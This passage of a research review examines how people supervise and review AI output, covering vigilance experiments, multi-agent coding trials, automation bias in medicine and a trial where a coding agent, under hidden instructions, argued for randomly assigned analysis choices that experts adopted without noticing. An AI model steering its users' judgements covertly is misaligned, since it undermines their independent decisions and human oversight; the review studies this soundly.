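Without corrections, misses tripled as tools became rarer, much as Wolfe had found, but the differences were no longer significant once corrections were allowed. The volunteers had apparently seen many of the tools they missed but pressed the wrong key out of habit, because they were answering in under three seconds and the answer was nearly always "no".

Later work by Wolfe's group found that people who searched more realistic pictures of luggage still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct themselves. Fleck and Mitroff's pictures contained separate objects on a white background. When objects overlap, a hasty searcher may never see the target, and so has no reason to correct the answer. How much harm a way to undo approvals would prevent in review similarly depends on how often developers who click "approve" too quickly realise it a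 moment later.

A reviewer who reads a diff for ten minutes works more like a radiologist than like someone pressing a key every few seconds. Radiologists typically spent 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and Fleck and Mitroff cite a large laboratory study in which the rarity of abnormalities had no significant effect on their accuracy. But Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found an effect when they added mammograms with known cancers to the ordinary workload of a screening practice, where cancer is rare. Readers missed about 30% of those cancers, compared with about 12% when they saw the same cases in a test in which half the patients had cancer. The laboratory study may have found no effect because radiologists who know they are being tested look harder at every image.

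The rarity of each type of fault also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who often finds and corrects missing error messages in an agent's code may be practising a search that misses a rare security hole.

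The question people try to answer also affects how much they miss. In the three experiments of *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, volunteers had to name the item in each display that looked most like a target, whether or not a target was there. They missed far fewer rare targets than people who only had to decide whether one was present. A code reviewer could do the equivalent by picking out the most suspicious lines of every diff before deciding whether to accept it. This would take longer than a glance, and the reviewer would still miss faults where the agent left something out.

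### What switching leaves behind

A person who supervises several agents also has to keep switching tasks. Leroy (2009), in *Why is it so hard to do my work?*, calls the thoughts that stay with an earlier task *attention residue*. Jarrett (2009), in *The surprising benefits of time pressure at work*, describes the two experiments behind the idea. In the first, 84 students worked on a word puzzle, half of them under time pressure. Some had a version with no solution, so they could not finish. All the students then had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words, and some of the words came from the puzzle. Students who recognised those words unusually fast were presumably still thinking about the puzzle.

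Students who had finished the puzzle under time pressure showed the least sign of this. In the second experiment, 78 students did a similar puzzle and then assessed job applicants' CVs. Again, those who had finished under time pressure did best, ahead of those who had finished without it. Leroy's explanation is that a deadline gives people a stronger sense that they are done with a task, and the students who had finished under pressure were the most confident that they had completed it.

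Interruptions to reviews of AI-generated work often come in the middle of a judgement. For example, a developer may have read half of a diff and begun to suspect a problem with dates when another agent sends a question about which database to use. Leroy's results suggest that the developer will still be thinking partly about the dates while answering. Time pressure on one task helped the students with the next, but a developer who rushes the first review may miss the problem with the dates.

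*Task interrupted* (2018), by Leroy and Theresa Glomb, offers a less risky remedy. It reports that people who have to leave a task unfinished find it easier to move on if they first make a plan for returning to it. The developer could write down that the dates on line 140 need a test and then turn to the database question. In both of Leroy's 2009 experiments, students changed tasks once, within an hour or so. A developer with several agents changes tasks many times a day and returns to the same ones, so the difficulty of switching could build up, or the developer could get used to it.

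### Supervising several machines at once

Experiments with drones, missiles and robots come closer to parallel work with agents, because the person supervises several machines of the same kind. In 2007 Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published an experiment in which 42 members of the US Navy supervised eight, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. The missiles flew themselves, but the operators had to redirect them when urgent targets appeared, while also answering messages and doing other secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, the operators performed significantly worse on three measures and knew less about what was going on.

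Cummings and Guerlain also found that performance fell once operators were busy for more than about 70% of the time. The fan-out formula assumes that the person can be busy all the time. In the earlier example of a coding agent that works alone for 20 minutes and then needs a five-minute review, the formula gives five agents, which would leave the developer no idle time. Three agents would keep the developer busy 60% of the time, and four would do so 80% of the time. If the 70% limit applied to this work, the developer should run three agents rather than five. But the limit comes from a task in which urgent events arrived unpredictably, whereas a finished diff can wait for review.

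Adding machines can reduce total output as well as output per machine. Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) had people steer four, eight or 12 robots through a simulated disaster site and look for victims through the robots' cameras. People achieved more in total with eight robots than with four, but less with 12 than with eight. Output per robot fell with each increase.

Reliable automation can raise the limit on how much one person can handle at once. In an experiment that Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang published in 2005, 36 licensed pilots flew one or two simulated drones while searching for targets on the ground and watching for faults in the drones' systems. Audible alerts helped them notice faults and fly the mission, and an autopilot also improved their search for targets. Both aids worked properly, though, so the pilots didn't have to decide when to doubt them.

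### From gauges to diffs

All of these machines differ from a coding agent in important ways. A pointer away from the middle of its scale is an obvious fault to anyone who looks at it within ten seconds. Looking away from a faulty diff for a moment does no harm, but a developer may read every line and still not notice that the code rounds a payment in the wrong direction. In the simulator, people missed faults mainly because they did not look. Reviewers of code or text can also miss faults because they do not understand what they are reading, and experiments with gauges cannot measure how often that happens.

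The volunteers also had little reason to care. Most were students, and their mistakes caused no real crashes and left them no damage to repair, whereas developers usually have to deal with the consequences of the code they merge. The experiments with pilots and controllers make it unlikely that low stakes fully explain the results, but those were simulations too.

The research transfers most directly to a different part of a developer's work, keeping track of what the agents are doing. When an agent stops to ask a question, fails with an error or finishes its task, the screen changes, much as a gauge's reading does. The developer can notice the change without understanding any code, but has to be looking at the right window.

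Long and colleagues found that developers who run several agents have trouble monitoring them with divided attention. In June 2026 they interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research organisation, half of them doctoral students on internships. Most ran three sessions at once. The interviewees estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several AI sessions running and 49% with one. They usually started a second session because they were waiting for the first, but one of them found that answering and redirecting five or six agents was full-time work again.

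All 14 interviewees described coordination and monitoring as a burden. They most often missed agents' questions and errors, which needed immediate attention, and found out later that the agent had been waiting. Ten arranged their screens to show every session at once, though in smaller windows that hid the details. The other four gave each agent a full screen. Both groups missed updates when they were concentrating on something else, as one would expect from the simulator experiments. One interviewee returned to the first window and could not remember what the agent there was supposed to be doing. Seven kept written notes for each session, similar to the plans for returning to a task that Leroy and Glomb recommend.

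The interviewees were volunteers who liked working this way enough to do it regularly, so their answers are little evidence about developers who tried it and gave up. But the interviews show that experienced users had not learned to avoid the problem.

### A trial with 16 developers

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that works alongside a developer's usual coding agents. An AI model reads the list of tasks, works out which of them depend on one another or change the same files, and proposes which agent should do what. The tool also records what each agent does, and a dashboard shows which agents are running, have finished or are waiting for an answer. A card turns yellow and blinks when an agent is waiting.

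In August 2026, 16 developers from the same company each worked on two small apps, one with ParallelPilot and one with GitHub Copilot alone. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of app and tool. The developers had 20 minutes per app to complete six tickets, each a short description of a fix or a feature. All had worked with parallel agents before, but 15 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced. The main results are below, with the developers' own ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

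| Average per developer | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Rating: tracking the agents took mental effort | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Rating: switching sessions disrupted focus | 4.50 | 2.69 | Yes |
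| Rating: noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Rating: felt in control of the agents | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Rating: interventions succeeded in redirecting the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| Rating: trusted the output | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |

The developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot, and 14 of the 16 finished all six tickets, compared with eight using Copilot alone. The true gain may have been larger, because those who finished early had no more tickets to work on, and six of the eight who started with ParallelPilot applied what they had learned from it when they went back to Copilot. But the developers knew which tool was new and worked for the company that had built it, which could have made their ratings more generous, though it is less likely to have affected the logs of completed tickets.

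The trial also cannot show that the dashboard produced the gain. The developers with ParallelPilot also had an AI model to plan the work, and one of them thought it planned better than they did. A plan that keeps agents from working in the same file could save a lot of time even for someone who never looked at the dashboard. However, the large rise in the rating for noticing when an agent needed help suggests that the dashboard contributed.

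Noticing that an agent needed help did not make developers much better at helping it. They rated their control over the agents and their success in redirecting them only slightly higher with ParallelPilot, and the differences could be due to chance. With 16 people, the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement, but it was large enough to detect differences of around two points in other ratings, so an improvement of that size in control is unlikely. Nine developers saw no difference in how easy the agents' output was to verify, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier with Copilot alone.

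The interviews after the trial suggest a reason. Two developers said that when they switched between sessions without the tool, they had to work out again what each agent was doing, which refreshed their memory of it. The dashboard's summary spared them this effort, but it also meant they no longer refreshed their memory. A third developer noticed that they tended to keep going and inspect the work less deeply when the tool showed the next step of the plan. Task switching has drawbacks, as in Leroy's experiments, but some of the effort it takes may help a person who must judge the result. These are the impressions of a few people after 20 minutes with a new tool, and the trial did not test how well anyone understood the code.

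Long and colleagues also did not test how well the developers reviewed the code. They told the developers that they did not have to review or merge the changes, and counted a ticket as complete after a light check that the code contained the change. Some of the extra tickets may therefore have contained faults that a proper review would have found. If each ticket needs a ten-minute review, a developer who goes from finishing 16 tickets an hour to finishing 27 increases the review time for each hour of work from about two hours and 40 minutes to about four and a half hours.

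## Experiments on accepting AI suggestions

People who get advice from a machine can make omission errors, by missing events it fails to announce, and commission errors, by following its wrong recommendations. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulator, some with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and some without. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that the instruments were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, the students who had it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

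The students were also tracking a target, so they may have trusted the aid because they were busy. Most later experiments gave people a single task, and many of them tested professionals.

### Wrong suggestions in medical diagnosis

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

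| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied result over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have rated 70% of the 40 mammograms correctly. Only the most experienced group did better, by about one percentage point. All three groups disagreed with about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they trusted the supposed AI too much on some images and too little on others.

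The experiment shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a specialist, but its percentages do not apply to hospitals, where a product that was wrong in 30% of cases would be unusually bad. The radiologists also read no mammograms without a suggestion, so part of the gap between the two columns may exist because correct suggestions helped them.

Other research on mammograms did compare aided with unaided reading. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of software that marks suspicious areas on the image. With the software, the share of cancers found rose by 1.6 percentage points among the least skilled readers and fell by 14.5 points among the six most skilled. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, there were 50 readers, and the most skilled did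 worse on cancers that were difficult to detect. Skill therefore did not protect these readers as experience had protected those in Dratsch's study. One possible reason is that the software sometimes leaves a difficult cancer unmarked, and skilled readers who would otherwise have found it take the missing mark as reassurance.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors respond to wrong advice that a language model gives in fluent prose, with reasons. The 44 doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for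 those whose advice contained no errors. Since only half of the cases had planted errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the overall gap of 12 percentage points.

That trial used good advice as its comparison, so some of the gap reflects help that the doctors did not get. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that also measured how they did without AI. Correct support made an accurate decision far more likely, and wrong support pushed accuracy below the unaided level. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and the benefit shrank markedly when the model's answers were biased. Inexperienced doctors are also less able to recognise bad suggestions.

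### Automation bias and anchoring

A doctor may also move part of the way towards a suggestion. *Anchoring* is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured anchoring separately from automation bias. They asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 microscope images. The pathologists did this first alone, then again two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. Each time, they worked under time pressure on half of the images.

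Suppose a pathologist working alone estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60%, and the pathologist then settles on 50%. The *weight of advice* is the distance the person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

(final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial) = (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. The calculation does not use the true percentage, so the same weight could mean that the AI turned a nearly correct estimate into a bad one (if the truth was 42%) or brought the pathologist closer to the truth (if it was 55%). Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted automation bias only when a pathologist abandoned a correct first estimate for wrong advice, and measured anchoring by how strongly any advice, right or wrong, affected the final estimate.

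They recorded automation bias at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. This rate depends partly on how often the system is wrong, because only wrong advice can lead someone to abandon a right answer. In Dratsch's experiment, the most experienced radiologists were 37 percentage points less accurate on the 30% of mammograms with wrong suggestions. That drop equals about 11% of all the mammograms, so the two sets of results are closer than they first appear.

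To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts each final estimate from the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's. They did this instead of averaging the weights because the weight formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the AI's and can produce extreme values when the two are close. In the model, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final estimate as the pathologist's own first estimate.

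It is less clear whether this should be called a bias. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving equal weight to well-intentioned, independent advice is generally rational, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way toward the advice. The pathologists were also more accurate overall with the AI than without it. If the AI was better than they were at this task, they may have moved too little toward its suggestions.

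Time pressure increased the influence of the AI's estimate and made errors from automation bias larger, but not more frequent. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. All the pathologists worked alone first, and none repeated the task without AI. Two estimates of the same image by the same person often differ, so some of the 7% that changed from right to wrong might have done so without AI.

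### When disagreeing takes effort

A pathologist can change a number in a second or two, but rejecting other kinds of AI output takes more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this extra work makes people accept more mistakes. The 2,784 participants, recruited online, each looked at ten tables from company reports. Above each table they saw a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, "according to the AI", and were asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written all the suggestions. They scored only the last seven tables, for which four of the suggestions were wrong.

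Half of the participants only had to mark a suggestion as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the correct value. As the researchers expected, participants with this extra work rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more incorrect ones. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. In a simple comparison, the group with extra work was slightly more accurate (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences among the participants.

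The extra work thus made people more likely to accept suggestions without making them worse at the task overall. It may also have prevented some needless corrections, because participants had to find the right value in the table before entering it and could discover that the suggestion was right. By the same reasoning, a developer who can reject a diff with one click, without writing what is wrong with it, may reject more good diffs as well as more bad ones.

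Two other changes made no clear difference. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, but this did not affect how people treated the other seven. Half of the participants were offered a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than those offered no bonus. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been trying their best, or that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach.

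The kind of mistake in a suggestion mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of the misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the wrong figures when spotting the error meant applying the rules for counting emissions. Only 21% of participants accepted one figure that was right for a reason most people outside the field would not know. No group did the task without suggestions, so the difficulty of the tables may have caused some of the participants' mistakes. Still, the results are a warning for code review, where a developer can spot a misspelt variable at a glance but needs to know the business to see that a discount applies to the wrong customers.

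In another set of experiments, money did change how people used AI. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants could decline to answer difficult questions. They designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. People often declined without AI but almost never did with it, whether they had asked for the advice or it simply appeared. Those with AI were right about a third as often as those without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones led people to seek and follow the advice less and to decline more often, though still much less often than people without AI.

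Beck's bonus went only to the top tenth and carried no penalty for mistakes, which may explain why it had no effect. Marcoccia and colleagues made every piece of advice wrong, so their experiments cannot show whether AI makes people more or less accurate in ordinary use. They do show that having an answer available can make people less willing to admit they don't know. For someone reviewing several candidates, the equivalent of "I don't know" is to reject them all or put off the decision.

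### A trial with 50 data analysts

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer, but much expert work involves choices that have no single right answer. People often assume that the human still makes these choices when an AI agent does the rest, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy or treatment has caused.

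Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The task was to estimate what an advisory programme had achieved for the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and then to recommend expanding or ending it. On the way, the analyst had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
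|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjusting for differences in level | Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time |
| Farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the programme |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm counts equally |

A coin flip set which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, with a separate flip for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned option honestly, without falsifying data, and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know the agent had been given a side, and none of them suspected it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

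On the four analytical choices, the analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have done so about half of the time. Put differently, an option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. This was one of four effects that the researchers had registered in advance for analysis:

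| Effect of the agent's preference on | Size in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The four analytical choices | +72 | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending something at odds with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |

The second and third effects were not statistically significant, but with only 50 people the trial was too small to rule out a substantial influence. The fourth shows that the agent also influenced analysts who had already taken a position. When the agent disagreed with them, they changed sides 60% of the time.

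The agent had a small direct effect on the recommendation, but it also influenced it through the four earlier choices. For example, a programme that raises yields per hectare can still look poor if the extra yield is expensive. In an exploratory analysis, predictions based only on the coin flips for those four choices were correct for 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

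When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

The trial has several limitations. The researchers registered their plan after 17 of the 50 participants had started. Late registration makes it easier to choose an analysis that suits the results, which matters more for the borderline and exploratory findings than for an effect of 72 points. The trial used one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and they might have resisted the AI's suggestions more on a subject they knew well. Almost a third had at most two years of experience in analysis.

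The agent also had instructions to take a side, which an ordinary agent would not have. Ordinary agents do still have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without these instructions, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. But an agent might argue less persistently for its own consistent preference than for a side it was told to take.

### Is following a good argument a mistake?

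None of the analysts made a commission error by choosing the agent's option, because both options were defensible. An analyst who has no strong view and accepts an honest argument is behaving much as people do with a knowledgeable colleague. Matějka and McKay's model predicts that a slight hint will settle the choice when two options seem about equally good and finding out more takes effort. The researchers don't call it a mistake either, and they point out that the usual definitions of relying too much or too little on AI need a right answer for comparison.

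However, the coin flips suggest that the arguments did little to help analysts find the better option. Most analysts who accepted the case for one method would presumably have accepted the case for the other if the coin had landed differently. They had learned why an option was reasonable but had no grounds for preferring it to the other. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and in 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

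Two equally defensible methods can lead to opposite recommendations, which matters a great deal to the farms. When that happens, the most useful thing an analyst can report is that the answer depends on the method. Turner would not sign an analysis without being able to explain why its choices suit the question and how the alternatives might change the conclusions. An analyst who has considered only the agent's option cannot explain either.

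The influence also becomes more serious when many people use the same agent. Ten analysts who decide independently how to measure success will get varied results, and a reader can compare them to see how uncertain the answer is. If all ten follow an agent that nearly always makes the same choices, their results will agree and seem more certain than they are. KIberblick notes that reviewers who look only for errors will miss this problem, since none of the choices is wrong.

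That 15% mentioned the agent is weaker evidence of a problem than it may seem. The researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, and people usually do so by giving reasons without saying where they first heard them. The analysts also recalled most of their decisions accurately. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

Professionals can fail to recognise what has influenced them, though. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices of houses and had estate agents and students value them. The estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, followed the asking price as closely as the students did. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents denied it and cited the property's features and their professional judgement. The data analysts left out the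 AI agent but did not deny its influence, so asking them about it directly would have been a better test of whether they knew.

It is also uncertain how much of the effect comes from the adviser being an AI, because the trial had no group in which a human colleague made the same arguments. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Roy and colleagues summarise, clinicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The wrong advice made them significantly less accurate, and the label made no difference.

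### Busy reviewers or difficult checks

Researchers disagree about why people accept wrong output. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey emphasise competing tasks, and in the simulator experiments people who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly every failure. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera challenged this view in a 2017 systematic review. They found automation bias in studies where people had only one task, typically a diagnosis, and the system's output was hard to verify.

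The more recent experiments support Lyell and Coiera's basic point. The radiologists, the pathologists and the people checking emissions tables each had a single task, and wrong suggestions still misled many of them. Verifying a mammogram rating, unlike checking a gauge, means repeating the radiologist's whole job, and even that doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

This does not show that the effort of checking is the main cause in every case. In Beck's experiment, people missed the most mistakes where checking required an understanding of the rules, as Lyell and Coiera would expect. But the tables may have been hard enough that people would have made the same mistakes without suggestions. An experiment needs a group that works without suggestions to separate bias from difficulty, and it needs to vary both proposed causes to separate their effects.

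Lyell and colleagues ran an experiment in 2017 with 120 medical students, who prescribed medicines using a simulated system. The system gave correct alerts, wrong alerts or none, and some prescriptions were more complex or came with interruptions. Wrong alerts led to more errors than no alerts, as expected, but neither the interruptions nor the extra complexity had a detectable effect on automation bias. This result doesn't fit either explanation well. However, a few interruptions are less demanding than flying, managing fuel and watching gauges at once, and the more complex prescriptions may still have been fairly easy to check.

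Both explanations may be partly right, because competing tasks and difficult checks use up the same limited effort. The pathologists had only one task, but a time limit made them rely more on the AI, much as a second task might have done. If competing tasks are the problem, someone supervising AI agents should do better with two agents than with five. But if the difficulty of checking is the problem, a developer with one agent will still be inclined to trust a 900-line diff, and a good set of tests would help more than running fewer agents.

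### Rejecting good advice

People also reject AI advice that they should take, a tendency called *algorithm aversion*. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even when it did better than humans overall. Roy and colleagues cite work in which people penalised a machine more than a human expert for the same error rate.

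A Danish experiment found a similar reluctance among doctors. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports on 372 general practitioners who estimated how likely a patient was to have a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis changed their estimates less than an equivalent rapid test did. The doctors knew rapid tests well, so they may have been reacting to the AI diagnosis being unfamiliar as much as to its coming from AI.

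Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work on up to six written cases, and let half of the doctors use a language model alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors with the model were at most slightly faster. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

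The doctors in Goh's trial decided for themselves what to ask the model, so they did not necessarily reject good advice. Some may never have received the answer it would have given to the full case. Later trials have had somewhat better results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions one in which a language model modestly improved doctors' work on patient care tasks, and other research suggesting larger benefits when doctors have had training or the model is part of a shared procedure.

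A reviewer who changes very little may be acting sensibly. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) had researchers edit abstracts for a hypothetical conference. When the researchers were not told who had written the abstracts, they edited the AI-written ones less than the human-written ones, often because the AI-written ones seemed more readable. Other researchers, judging the edited abstracts without knowing their source, were about as likely to accept either kind. Deference to AI cannot explain the lighter editing, since the editors did not know that an AI was involved.

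About 1,200 of the participants in Beck's experiment had completed a survey of their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate, even though they rejected more correct suggestions. But four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so a person who rejected all seven without reading any of the tables would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 43% for a person who accepted them all. The same scepticism could make people less accurate with a system that is usually right.

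Suppose a sceptical developer accepts 30% of faulty diffs and rejects 30% of good ones, while a trusting developer accepts 45% of faulty diffs and rejects 20% of good ones. If four diffs in seven are faulty, the sceptic makes the right decision 70% of the time and the trusting developer 66%. If only 5% are faulty, the sceptic is still right 70% of the time, but the trusting developer is right 79% of the time. Over 1,000 diffs at that 5% rate, the sceptic would accept 15 faulty ones instead of about 22, but would also reject 95 more good ones. The extra caution is worthwhile only if accepting a faulty diff does at least about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

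## Experiments on authorship and on choosing among several outputs

People remember words better if they produced them than if they only read them, which psychologists call the *generation effect*. In a typical experiment, volunteers read some complete pairs of words, such as "above–below", finish others themselves, such as "open–cl____", and later remember more of the words they finished. In all five experiments reported in *The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978), people did better with the words they had generated, whether they had to recognise or recall them. In 2007 Sharon Bertsch and colleagues combined 86 studies and put the average advantage at about nine percentage points.

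*Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, by McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, compares explanations of the effect using 1,653 estimates from 310 experiments. One theory attributes it to mental effort, and another to the links between a word and its cue. The paper also discusses experiments in which people remembered more when they had more freedom over what to produce. By that logic, a developer who writes a detailed specification for an agent, as Willison does, should remember the plan well but few of the details that the agent filled in. A developer who types one sentence and picks one of four diffs has generated very little of the plan or the details.

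Memory for programs seems to follow a similar pattern to memory for word pairs, although programs are much longer. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed the work of 55 computer science students who each wrote three short programs. Some could use ChatGPT, and the others could search the web without AI. The students answered ten questions about the tasks and their own solutions immediately afterwards and again 48 hours later, without seeing the code.

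| Average | With ChatGPT | Web search only |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the programs | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code that students called their own | 45% | 81% |

Both groups forgot very little over the two days, so the students with ChatGPT apparently never took in some of the details. Bergh and Vassar summarise an earlier study in which AI help had no significant effect on what beginners learning Python retained, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

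Poor recall matters less when a developer is reviewing a change with the diff open. It matters more when the developer returns to an agent after spending half an hour with three other agents, or reviews the tenth change to a program and needs to know what the first nine did.

### Learning to find faults

Reviewers also need to know enough to see what is wrong with the code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers still acquire this knowledge when AI helps them. Anthropic, which supported the research, points out that people will need these skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes work.

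The 52 developers used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, as fast as they could. Half of them had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI help. In earlier pilot studies, many people in the group without AI had used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin checked screen recordings in the main trial.

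The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives it as 17%. They did not finish significantly faster, but all of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time. The group with AI also rated their own learning lower, so they seem to have had some idea of what they had missed.

The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown in advance, but their explanation is plausible. Both groups read a lot of code, while the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to work out how to fix them. Someone who sees only an agent's finished work may likewise learn to follow the code without learning how it tends to fail.

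Developers with AI used it in very different ways, which Shen and Tamkin sorted into six patterns after watching the recordings:

| How developers used the AI | Number | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
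| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The two developers who had the AI write the code and then questioned it about the result scored highest. They wrote no more of the code than the four who only pasted it in, and spent about four and a half minutes longer. Two people are far too few to show that this method works, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more capable ones may have asked more questions. If the pattern holds, reviewers can understand code they did not write, as long as they do some of the thinking that writing it would have required.

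Other trials support the idea that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a later test taken without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials with 1,222 people in total, AI help improved performance at first but lowered it afterwards by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was greatest among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

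These trials all measured learning, and none tested how many faults people find in an agent's work. A developer who already knows a library may lose little by letting an agent write the code, but someone who has never used it and accepts the first diff that runs will be no better prepared to judge the next diff.

### Fresh eyes

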